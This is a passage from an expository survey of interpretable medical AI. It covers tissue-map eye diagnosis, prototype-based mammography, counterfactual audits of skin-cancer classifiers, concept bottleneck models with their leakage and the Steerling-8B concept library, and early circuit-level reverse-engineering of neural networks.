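De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using their later medical records to establish the right referral. It was wrong in 5.5% of cases. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans, and the best two were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases, about as often as the system. The other six did significantly worse. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them did nearly as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

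The team also trained a network to predict the referral from the scan without a tissue map. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so the readable tissue map did not change accuracy. This supports Rudin's claim that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without a large loss of accuracy.

The map lets a clinician check whether the system has missed a pocket of fluid or labeled a shadow as tissue. The system shows where a scan is ambiguous by using five copies of the mapping network, whose maps match on clear structures and may differ on unclear ones. However, if the map is correct but the referral recommendation looks wrong, the clinician has no rule or curve to examine that explains how the system got from one to the other. The comparison with eight experts also doesn't show whether clinicians would make better decisions with the map.

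### Comparing a lesion with stored examples

Radiologists often explain a judgement by pointing to a similar case. In 2019, a group at Duke University that included Rudin built an image classifier that works similarly. It learns prototypes, which are small patches of training images, and classifies a new image by how closely parts of it resemble them. The group tested it on images of birds.

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to mammograms. They compared a heat map to a highlight on a vase, which doesn't show whether the vase's pattern is Roman or Asian. A probability of cancer alone would not help much either. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so lowering an estimate from 95% to 5% would not change that recommendation.

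The model first classifies the margin, or edge, of a lesion as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (spiky). It divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and represents each patch by 512 numbers. It then measures the squared distance d between those numbers and the numbers for a prototype, and converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

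ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 10 scores 0.1, so only very close matches count for much. The model averages the nine best-matching patches for each prototype and adds up the results to get a score for each margin type. Another formula turns these into a malignancy score:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

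The first version of the model was accurate but often relied on parts of the image that had nothing to do with the margin. The team therefore had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. Training penalised a prototype for matching anything outside the marked areas, or for matching any part of a lesion with a different type of margin. At an assumed 10 minutes an image, marking 30 images would take 5 hours, whereas marking all of the roughly 377 training images would take about 63. The full collection of 1,136 images from 484 patients also had simpler annotations, for which radiologists had drawn a rectangle around each lesion and named its margin type.

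| | Model of Barnett and colleagues | Earlier prototype network | Opaque network with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of the most active pixels inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Share inside the marked part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

The test set had only 78 images, so the differences in AUC could easily be chance. The networks differed much more in which parts of the image they used. Both comparison networks took about half of their evidence from outside the lesion. The new model took its evidence from inside the lesion, although more than half of its most active pixels fell outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

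For malignancy, the model's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an opaque network without the margin stage and 0.91 for radiologists who had more information than the model. The uncertainty ranges overlap on 75 images, but restricting the model to margins may still reduce accuracy. Barnett and colleagues also report that the model's margin labels matched their radiologist's more closely than radiologists' labels matched one another in other studies. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model was trained on the same radiologist's labels and could have picked up personal habits along with medical knowledge.

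A radiologist can quickly review all 11 prototypes in the model and ask engineers to remove any that show something irrelevant. The team started with 15 prototypes, and removing four lowered the AUC by only 0.004.

It is less certain that the radiologist would understand the matches. The model measures similarity with 512 unlabeled numbers. Two patches may be close because both contain spikes, or because they have the same brightness or grain, and the display looks the same in either case. Each patch's numbers also depend on the pixels around it, so the highlighted spot can be smaller than the area the network used. Barnett and colleagues write that the explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. This is true of the step from similarities to margin type, but the layers that produce the 512 numbers are as opaque as in any other network. The team suggested a study with radiologists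 as future work, which could test whether people see the same resemblance that the model computes.

### Dermatologists describe what changes a verdict

Hospitals and consumers also use classifiers that others have already built, so specialists cannot influence the training. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues showed how dermatologists can examine such classifiers from the outside. They audited five that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and the others came from academic research or followed the design of a competition winner.

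Heat maps are poorly suited to skin. A dermatologist may care about the number of colours in a mole or the overall tint of a photograph, and neither has a location of its own. DeGrave and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that alters images, to produce counterfactuals: versions of a photograph that differ just enough to change the classifier's verdict. The generator G takes a photograph x and a target score c, and training pushes it to satisfy these conditions:

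- The altered image G(x, c) looks like a real photograph.
- The classifier f gives it the target score, so f(G(x, c)) ≈ c.
- Altering the image back recovers the original, so G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x.

An earlier version of the technique compared each altered image with real images that had received the same score, which could add irrelevant changes. If photographs with high scores happened to contain more rulers, for example, the generator might have drawn rulers even though they had no effect on the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues removed this source of irrelevant changes by comparing the altered images with real photographs of every kind.

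For each photograph, the generator made one version the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, looked at the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team then turned these descriptions into a list of choices to save time.

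The audit used 192 photographs and five classifiers, or 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so each dermatologist needed about 24 hours, or 48 for the two of them. This excludes the time they spent earlier rejecting images with visible defects. The computing took longer, because each classifier needed two generators, one for close-up images made with a dermatoscope and one for ordinary photographs, and each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

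### What the audit found

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually moved the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a bluish-white veil, which dermatologists use as well. ModelDerm, one of the academic classifiers, treated darker pigment as a sign of a harmless lesion when given dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data.

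The classifiers also used the skin around the lesion. Hair usually shifted their predictions for dermatoscope images towards benign, while brown spots or a pink tint shifted predictions towards benign in some classifiers and towards melanoma in others. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently shifted predictions towards melanoma. The effect was strongest in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit doesn't show which mattered. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

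DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these findings without a generator or a dermatologist, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a formula and recording the classifiers' scores. As the audit had suggested, DeepDerm, another academic classifier, rated images as more benign when they were made pinker, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. This is strong evidence for the effect of colour. The team had no reliable way to add or remove most other attributes, such as a pigment network, without changing something else, so findings about those attributes depend more heavily on the generators.

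The dermatologists could report only differences they noticed and could put into words. A subtle texture that strongly affected a classifier might appear in every pair without anyone mentioning it. How often they mentioned an attribute is therefore only a rough guide to its importance.

Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier whose reasons are closer to an expert's can therefore still perform worse. All five classifiers did poorly on a separate set of 282 biopsied lesions from patients with a wider range of skin tones.

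An audit gives developers the chance to fix problems, according to an author quoted by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. The repairs are a separate step. The institute also expects the approach to work in radiology and pathology. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes a radiology experiment in which medical students and doctors see two X-rays of the same patient, one altered to show a different condition, and try to identify the real one.

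### New scanners, diseases and models

Much of this work has to be repeated when the equipment changes. De Fauw and colleagues designed their system to limit this repetition. When they moved to a scanner from another manufacturer, whose images looked very different, they retrained only the mapping network, which recognises tissues in the scans. They could reuse the referral network, trained on almost 15,000 cases, because a tissue map has the same meaning whichever scanner produced the image. Referral accuracy held up in a test with 116 patients. Each new type of scanner still requires someone to label tissues in new slices, but not to diagnose thousands of patients again.

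The tissue map has 15 classes, so a disease that shows itself in some other way would need a new class and new drawings. The mammography model covers three types of margin, and Barnett and colleagues left out lesions with a fourth type because they had only 41 examples. They think the method could be extended to lesion shape with little change, but they expect difficulty with clusters of calcium deposits, which have more categories and vary greatly in size.

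Audits go out of date when developers replace a model. DeGrave and colleagues could not examine the newer version of ModelDerm, which had a CE mark for use in Europe, because its developers declined to release it. Skin classifiers have since improved. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a *JAMA Dermatology* study with 652 physicians and 1,117 cases, in which physicians at every level of experience outperformed an older type of network. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) reports on research in the same journal in which a newer model matched physicians with 3 to 10 years of experience, but specialists with more than 10 years did better.

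These accuracy figures do not show whether the newer model responds to hair or a pink tint. At the rate of the 2023 audit, finding out would take about 10 hours of dermatologists' time per model, and new generators would have to be trained. A regulator could do that for a few widely used products, but it would be harder to justify for every update, and the developers would have to give the auditors access to the model each time.

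## Concepts chosen by experts and labelled by people or machines, from 2020

De Fauw and colleagues put a readable stage inside a network, but their tissue map suits only one kind of eye scan. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described a more general design. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "bone spur". A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone.

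Researchers had built models like this for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues converted a modern network by giving one of its layers exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as an X-ray, and g is a large network that predicts the concept values ĉ. A much smaller model, f, turns those values into the output ŷ. Each training example needs the right answer y and the right concept values c. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far ĉ is from c, and the prediction loss, L_Y, measures how far ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

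- Independent training fits g and f separately, and f learns from the labelled concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network.

### Knees and birds

The team tested the design on 36,369 knee observations, each with an X-ray that radiologists had graded for arthritis. The model predicted the grade, from 0 to 3, through ten concepts describing bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. A second dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

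| Model | Error in knee grade | Share of birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, which give large mistakes more weight than small ones. Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on this task, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same signs to decide the grade, so the ten concepts contain most of the information the model needs. The birds were harder to describe in 112 attributes, and even the joint model was 2.4 points worse than the ordinary network.

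Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from the ordinary networks after training. For birds, this got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. If experts already know which concepts matter, training on them is better than looking for them afterwards.

Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. The team pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears against many backgrounds and the background is a poor guide to it. The agar in the sugar beet study was a similar misleading cue, but people had to find it and rule it out.

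### Correcting a concept

In a concept correction, a person replaces a wrongly predicted concept with the right value while the model is in use. Suppose the second part of a knee model uses this formula, with invented numbers:

grade = 0.3 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spur

The network scores an X-ray at 1.8 for narrowing and 1.6 for bone spur, so the predicted grade is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.8 = 2.18. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.38. The radiologist can also change a score just to see, for example, whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were normal.

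A radiologist's correction affects only the current X-ray, so the radiologist may have to correct the same false spur again for the next patient. By contrast, a physician who redraws a curve in GAM Changer changes every later prediction.

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by copying the correct values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second part had learned from correct values.

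These gains are probably overstated. A single radiologist had judged most of the concepts, so the "right" value was often one person's opinion. Nobody had assessed most of the concepts for patients never graded as having arthritis, so the researchers filled in zeros. Giving the model one of those zeros therefore reveals something about the grade it is supposed to predict.

The bird labels have the same problem more severely. Online workers who were not bird experts described each photograph, and the researchers then gave every bird of a species the majority description. A "corrected" wing colour is therefore the species' usual colour, even if the bird in the photograph looks different.

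The knee model also left out eight concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The network had too few examples to learn these signs, and including them made the grades less accurate. The model therefore gives no score for cysts that a radiologist who sees one could correct.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives bone spurs a score of 0.7 in older patients and 0.9 in younger ones. Both scores mean that a spur is present, but the second part of the model can use the difference to estimate age, which helps it predict the grade. A radiologist who reads a bone spur score of 0.7 cannot tell that it also carries information about age. If the radiologist confirms the spur by setting the score to 1, that information is lost and the prediction may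 get worse.

Joint training encourages leakage, because any useful information that passes through the scores lowers the prediction loss. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee data, the scores matched the radiologists' labels less closely, and replacing the scores with the correct values slightly increased the error.

They had also used λ = 0.01 for the joint bird model, and correcting its concepts did not improve its accuracy. The team suspected this was partly due to how they converted the corrections into scores. Leakage is another possible reason, and it could also explain some of the joint model's lead over the other two bottleneck models.

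### Robots with unfamiliar feet

With real data, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 had used the bird photographs. The bird labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective, and correcting them has no clear practical use. They therefore created artificial tasks for which they knew the right answer to every question.

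In one task, models sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck model trained on the seven concepts in the true rule was right 84.5% of the time, rising to 92.0% after perfect corrections.

Another version simulated annotators who had seen only some of the robots. Their list of concepts included the six foot shapes in the training images, but the test images had ten. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model scored 85.7%. It was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet but 77% of the others, because corrections could not add concepts missing from the list. Three newer designs, which pass extra information from the image alongside the concepts, did not beat the ordinary network either.

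People also make mistakes when they correct a model. The team simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. This expert raised the accuracy of the seven-concept model from 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot. Correcting every uncertain concept raised it only to 86.0%, because the expert had more chances to replace a correct value with a wrong one.

A language model was right about as often as the expert, but its corrections achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert's. Most of the model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who should make the corrections.

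An expert's rule can also make corrections less valuable. When Skirzyński and colleagues barred the model from counting knees as evidence against one robot type, its accuracy before corrections improved, because it had been bad at detecting knees. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, a loss that can't be seen from the uncorrected accuracy alone.

### Checking three concepts instead of 27

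A person who checks a few concepts may not have to review the whole case. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with Sudoku boards. A board has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and all 27 must be correct for the board to be valid, just as some documents are valid only if every section is in order. Each model had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided, and it passed the rest to a person.

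The ordinary network was confident enough to decide only 2.6% of the boards. The concept bottleneck model decided 79.8%, and 84.0% when a person checked up to three concepts on each board it had passed on. The team subtracted the cost of this checking:

work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts checked per board

With up to three checks, the work saved was 81.9% (84.0% − 2.1%). When people checked every concept on those boards, the model decided 88.5% of all boards, but the work saved fell to 74.5%.

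If each of the 27 predictions for a board has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 24% of boards will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁷). A 3% chance raises that share to 56%. With blurrier images, the model decided only 58.8% of boards without help. A diagnosis rarely requires 27 conditions to hold at once, so a hospital should not expect the same savings.

### Dermatologists with sliders

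Koh and colleagues and Skirzyński and colleagues used software to make the corrections, whereas *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections made by people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten images showed melanoma or a harmless growth. They could see the model's prediction and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Moving a concept's slider updated the prediction.

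Seven of the twelve used the sliders, making 93 corrections. Furby and colleagues counted 48 of these as attempts to fix an error, because the person had moved the slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. They counted the other 45, which included repeated changes and in-between values, as attempts to find out how the model worked. These motives are reasonable guesses based on how the sliders moved. Only 14 corrections changed the model's prediction.

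Participants who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. Participants reported giving little weight to the model's predictions, which was sensible because the model was right about only 70% of these images. With twelve people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The corrections generally improved the accuracy of the concept scores but not of the model's predictions, whereas the simulations by Koh and colleagues showed large gains. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relied on different concepts from those the dermatologists considered important.

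They also argue that corrections helped people trust the model to the right degree. People who made no corrections agreed with the model on 82% of images, more often than it was right. On images where people made corrections, they agreed with its original prediction 66% of the time. But people may have made corrections when they already disagreed with the model. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to make corrections, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

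In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Those who saw the concept scores, such as the total of their cards, chose the best move more often than those who saw only the advice. Using the sliders did not significantly improve their choices further, though it made people agree with the model more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the concepts, which takes users less time than correcting them.

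### The price of a label

An ordinary image classifier needs one answer per training image. A concept bottleneck model also needs a value for every concept, which adds a factor to the formula for human work:

human hours = items × concepts per item × time per concept × judges per concept × repetitions

One radiologist judging all ten concepts for each of the 36,369 knee observations would need about 1,010 hours, assuming 10 seconds per concept. The original bird dataset had 312 attributes per photograph, and labelling every photograph at 2 seconds per attribute would take more than 2,000 hours.

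Some of this labelling doesn't require a specialist. In a chest X-ray dataset described in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a layperson can recognise a fracture or a medical device, but recognising an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and other findings require a radiologist. The concept labels came from reports that radiologists had already written, so nobody had to examine the images again. But a finding has no label if the radiologist did not mention it.

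Hand-labelling becomes impractical when a field has thousands of concepts. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, worked with a catalogue of 18,354 physical abnormalities in patients. People had labelled 228 research abstracts by hand, which covered only 431 of the abnormalities, or 2.35%. A pipeline of language models labelled 54,301 abstracts and covered 69%. People would have needed about 9,000 hours to label that many abstracts, assuming 10 minutes each.

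The pipeline summarised each abstract as a list of claims and proposed concept names for each claim. Software matched the names to the catalogue. A second language model then removed irrelevant concepts, added missing ones and discarded abstracts with poor labels. On the abstracts that people had labelled, 71% of the pipeline's labels matched a human label, but it found only 45% of the human labels. With a less familiar catalogue of biological processes, only 20% of its labels matched.

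The researchers examined 104 labels from the second catalogue that had counted as errors. For 17% of them, the text supported the label and the human annotators had missed it. More than half went too far beyond the text, for example by turning a partial clue into a broad claim about a disease process.

They also trained models to recognise the biological processes in new abstracts. A model trained on 200 hand-labelled abstracts scored at least 38.5 out of 100, while no model trained only on machine labels scored above 18.5. But when a concept was absent from the training data, large sets of machine labels helped models get closer to the right part of the catalogue. For a hospital, machine labels would be most useful for rare findings, with human labels for the common ones.

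### Label-free methods

Label-free methods build a concept bottleneck model without human concept labels. A language model can write the list of concepts, and a model trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, can estimate how well each image matches each concept. An expert may still read the list, but nobody checks the estimates image by image.

Skirzyński and colleagues tried three versions of this on the robots. They then corrected every uncertain concept with the right value:

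| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after perfect corrections |
|---|---|---|
| True rule, correct labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list, correct labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With machine-made labels, perfect corrections made the models less accurate. To find out why, the team instead rounded the models' own concept scores to 0 or 1, so a score of 0.7, for example, became 1. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the corrections, even though rounding did not change which concepts the models judged to be present. The models had therefore relied on the exact scores, which carried information beyond the named concepts. The team found similar drops on two real datasets.

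This is strong evidence of leakage. A physician using such a model would see familiar medical terms, but correcting the model on one could make the diagnosis less reliable. Developers can run the rounding test without experts, and it would be sensible to require it before a hospital relies on corrections. One of the newer designs lost almost no accuracy in these tests, but corrections did not improve its accuracy.

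### Making a library of 33,732 concepts

Nobody could list by hand all the concepts that a general language model might need. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Its concepts come from an automated pipeline called Atlas, which works as follows:

1. A language model reads 44 million short passages from web pages, academic texts, mathematics and code. It gives each passage about 10 to 15 tags, for a total of 14 million different tags.
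2. Software sorts the tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong together. A language model rates how coherent each group is, and the software drops about 17,000.
3. The language model gives each remaining group a name and a one-sentence description. Further rounds merge near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts.
4. About 126 labels from fixed lists, covering matters such as tone and references to demographic groups, bring the total to 33,732.
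5. A smaller model learns to assign these labels from 2.3 million passages. It then labels the whole training collection of 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 11 billion passages.

At one minute per passage, people would need more than 180 million hours for the last step.

A language model rated how relevant the labels were to their passages from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts made from them averaged 3.50, and the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted any score of 2 or more as a success, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present. People also rated the tags and concepts for samples of 50 passages, and scored them about 0.4 points higher than the judging model did.

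### Adding up concepts

Steerling-8B is a transformer that learned to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks rather than strictly one token at a time. Its concept stage comes after the last transformer layer. It splits the running total for each token into three parts:

running total = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from Atlas. The unnamed ones are patterns that the model finds for itself during training, and it has many more of them. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it fits the position. The calculation is linear, so each score is also a sum:

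score = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + remainder · W

Here kᵢ is the strength of named concept i at this position, from 0 to 1. Kᵢ is a list of numbers representing the concept, and W is a similar list for the candidate token. Their product, Kᵢ · W, measures how strongly the concept favours that token. The letters u and U denote the same quantities for the unnamed concepts. A concept with a strength of 0.8 and a product of 1.5 with a token adds exactly 1.2 to that token's score. A reader can therefore rank the concepts behind a word, much as a physician can rank the terms behind a risk estimate in an additive model.

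The Atlas labels cover whole passages, so the model has to learn for itself which tokens express a concept. During training, it combines the strengths at the individual tokens:

probability that the passage contains the concept = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If the strengths at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One strong match anywhere in the passage is enough to make the probability high.

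Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept as the model writes, which Madsen and colleagues call steering. Steering resembles concept correction, but there is usually no right value to restore. When the team subtracted a concept about academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely.

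To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones early in training, as in independent training. They did this less often as training went on, so leakage remained possible. In their example, a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender. Its contribution to each score would still be exact, but its name would only partly describe what it represents.

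### Do larger models become easier to read?

To test how interpretability changes with size, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with a concept stage, using amounts of computing that differed by a factor of about a thousand. They tracked four proxy measures, and all four improved as computing increased. The results for Steerling-8B itself were:

| Measure | What it tests | Steerling-8B |
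|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the predicted concepts match the Atlas labels (lower is better) | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Whether named and unnamed concepts carry overlapping information (lower is better) | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | How much of each score comes from named and unnamed concepts together | 87.6% |
| Concept alignment | Whether the words a concept favours fit its name, as judged by a language model | 3.77 out of 5 |

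The steady improvement is evidence against the common assumption that larger models must be harder to understand. The loss of accuracy also seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Its concept stage holds about 4% of its parameters, and that share would shrink in a larger model.

The individual figures are less impressive than they look. The contribution of 87.6% includes the unnamed concepts, so people may be able to read less than that share of the model's reasons. Training pushes the unnamed concepts to absorb whatever the named ones miss, so the figure could be high even if the named concepts contributed little. A separate figure for the named concepts would be much more informative.

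The concept loss is also hard to interpret, but because the labels are sparse. In a test of Atlas, each passage had only about eight of the 33,732 labels. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.002. The decline in this loss across the smaller models is therefore better evidence than its final value that they learned the concepts.

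None of the four measures tests directly for leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues' rounding test could be adapted to do so by rounding the concept strengths and checking how much worse the model's predictions become.

### Nine people and 100 concepts

A language model named the Atlas concepts, and a language model can give a convincing name to a group of tags that have little in common. Madsen and colleagues therefore asked people to check a sample. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in its passages, using this ratio:

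lift = share of the word in the concept's passages / share of the word in all passages

If a word makes up 0.5% of the words in a concept's passages but 0.001% of all words, its lift is 500.

Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, but not the machine's names for them. They wrote a name for each list and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable as a concept in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

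In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. They did not know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The raters clearly told good names from wrong ones, and they preferred the machine's names to those written by people. One possible reason is that the language model saw 50 to 100 tags for each group, while the participants saw only the list of words. Even so, the ratings are good evidence that Atlas can produce sensible names.

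The 100 concepts make up about 0.3% of the library, and the 34 in the second round about 0.1%. A small sample can show whether a naming process usually works, but not which of the remaining names are wrong. The 55% figure is also not a direct estimate for the whole library, because the team didn't sample subject areas in proportion to their size. It took ten concepts from each of the nine largest areas and ten from all the others combined, although science alone accounts for 38% of the library. People checked ten of the roughly 2,700 concepts in medicine.

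The study also tested the names against the training text, not against the model. It shows that people can recognise many of the concepts in the passages that Atlas labelled. The evidence that a concept's strength inside Steerling-8B rises when the model processes text about that subject, and that nothing else affects it, comes instead from the four automated measures, one of which depends on another language model's judgement.

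Guide Labs built the library and the model, chose the measures and ran the human study, so an independent test would be valuable. Having three people check each concept's name, at one minute each, would take about 1,700 hours in total. Checking the labels on all 11 billion passages would be impractical, and errors in those labels can change what a concept means inside the model without changing its name.

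Better names would still explain only the last step of the calculation. The concept strengths are computed by the layers of a transformer, which Madsen and colleagues do not claim people can read. Suppose the model gives a concept about heart failure a high strength for a note that rules out heart failure. A physician could lower the strength, but to find out why it was high, someone would have to examine the attention heads and units that produced it.

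## Researchers reverse-engineer neural networks by hand, from 2020

To find out why a network gave a concept a high strength, researchers have to work out a calculation that nobody designed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how the models do most of what they do.

Most people who do this work are machine-learning researchers. Medical training gives no special advantage in working out what an attention head does.

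Researchers were already inspecting single units by hand in the mid-2010s. According to Barez and colleagues, these researchers found that the early layers of an image network detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. In networks trained on text, they found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. From 2020, researchers also tried to explain how such parts work together.

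### Ten units that detect curves

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that features are the basic parts of a neural network, that weights connect features into circuits that each carry out one behaviour, and that different networks learn similar features and circuits. They described all three claims as speculative. They based the first two on thousands of hours spent studying units, mainly in the image classifier InceptionV1, but had only anecdotal evidence for the third.

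Their best-tested example was a family of ten units in an early layer, each of which responds to curves at a different angle. They offered seven kinds of evidence:

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Generated an image that makes a unit as active as possible | The image shows curves |
| Looked at the photographs that activate the unit most | They contain curves at the expected angle |
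| Drew artificial curves, lines and corners | The unit responds to curves near its angle, and much less to straight lines and sharp corners |
| Rotated the photographs | As one unit's activity falls, its neighbour's rises |
| Read the weights from the layer before | The weights describe a way to detect curves |
| Checked which later units use the output | They include detectors for circles and spirals |
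| Set the weights of a new network by hand | It behaves much like the original |

Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a small grid of weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the detector activates when short pieces of curve line up. Inputs from detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to build artificial curve detectors without training, and these responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones. This is unusually strong evidence for the account, because a mistaken one would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

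The results for photographs were less clear. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups, from clear curves to curves at the wrong angle, without seeing how active the unit was. Images that activated it strongly nearly always showed curves. But the unit was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. When the researchers weighted images by their contribution to the unit's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

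The researchers then looked at which parts of the unlabelled images had activated the unit, and found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages from looking at hundreds of curves, which made faint ones hard to judge. The labels may well have been wrong, although people who expect curves can also see them in an ambiguous picture.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, from a generated image and a few photographs. A researcher can therefore form a plausible description of a unit in seconds, but may need months to check that it passes seven kinds of test.

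### Activation patching

In InceptionV1, researchers could interpret many of the weights between neighbouring layers directly. This is harder in a transformer, where every part adds to the same running total and can affect any later part. Researchers therefore rely more on experiments, most commonly activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace one part's activity with its activity on a different input, and measure how the output changes.

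Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain the method with three parts. Part A affects part B directly, and also indirectly through part C. Suppose that in a hospital's network A detects fever in a patient's note, C estimates the chance of infection and B is the risk score, with these invented formulas:

C = 2A

B = 3A + C

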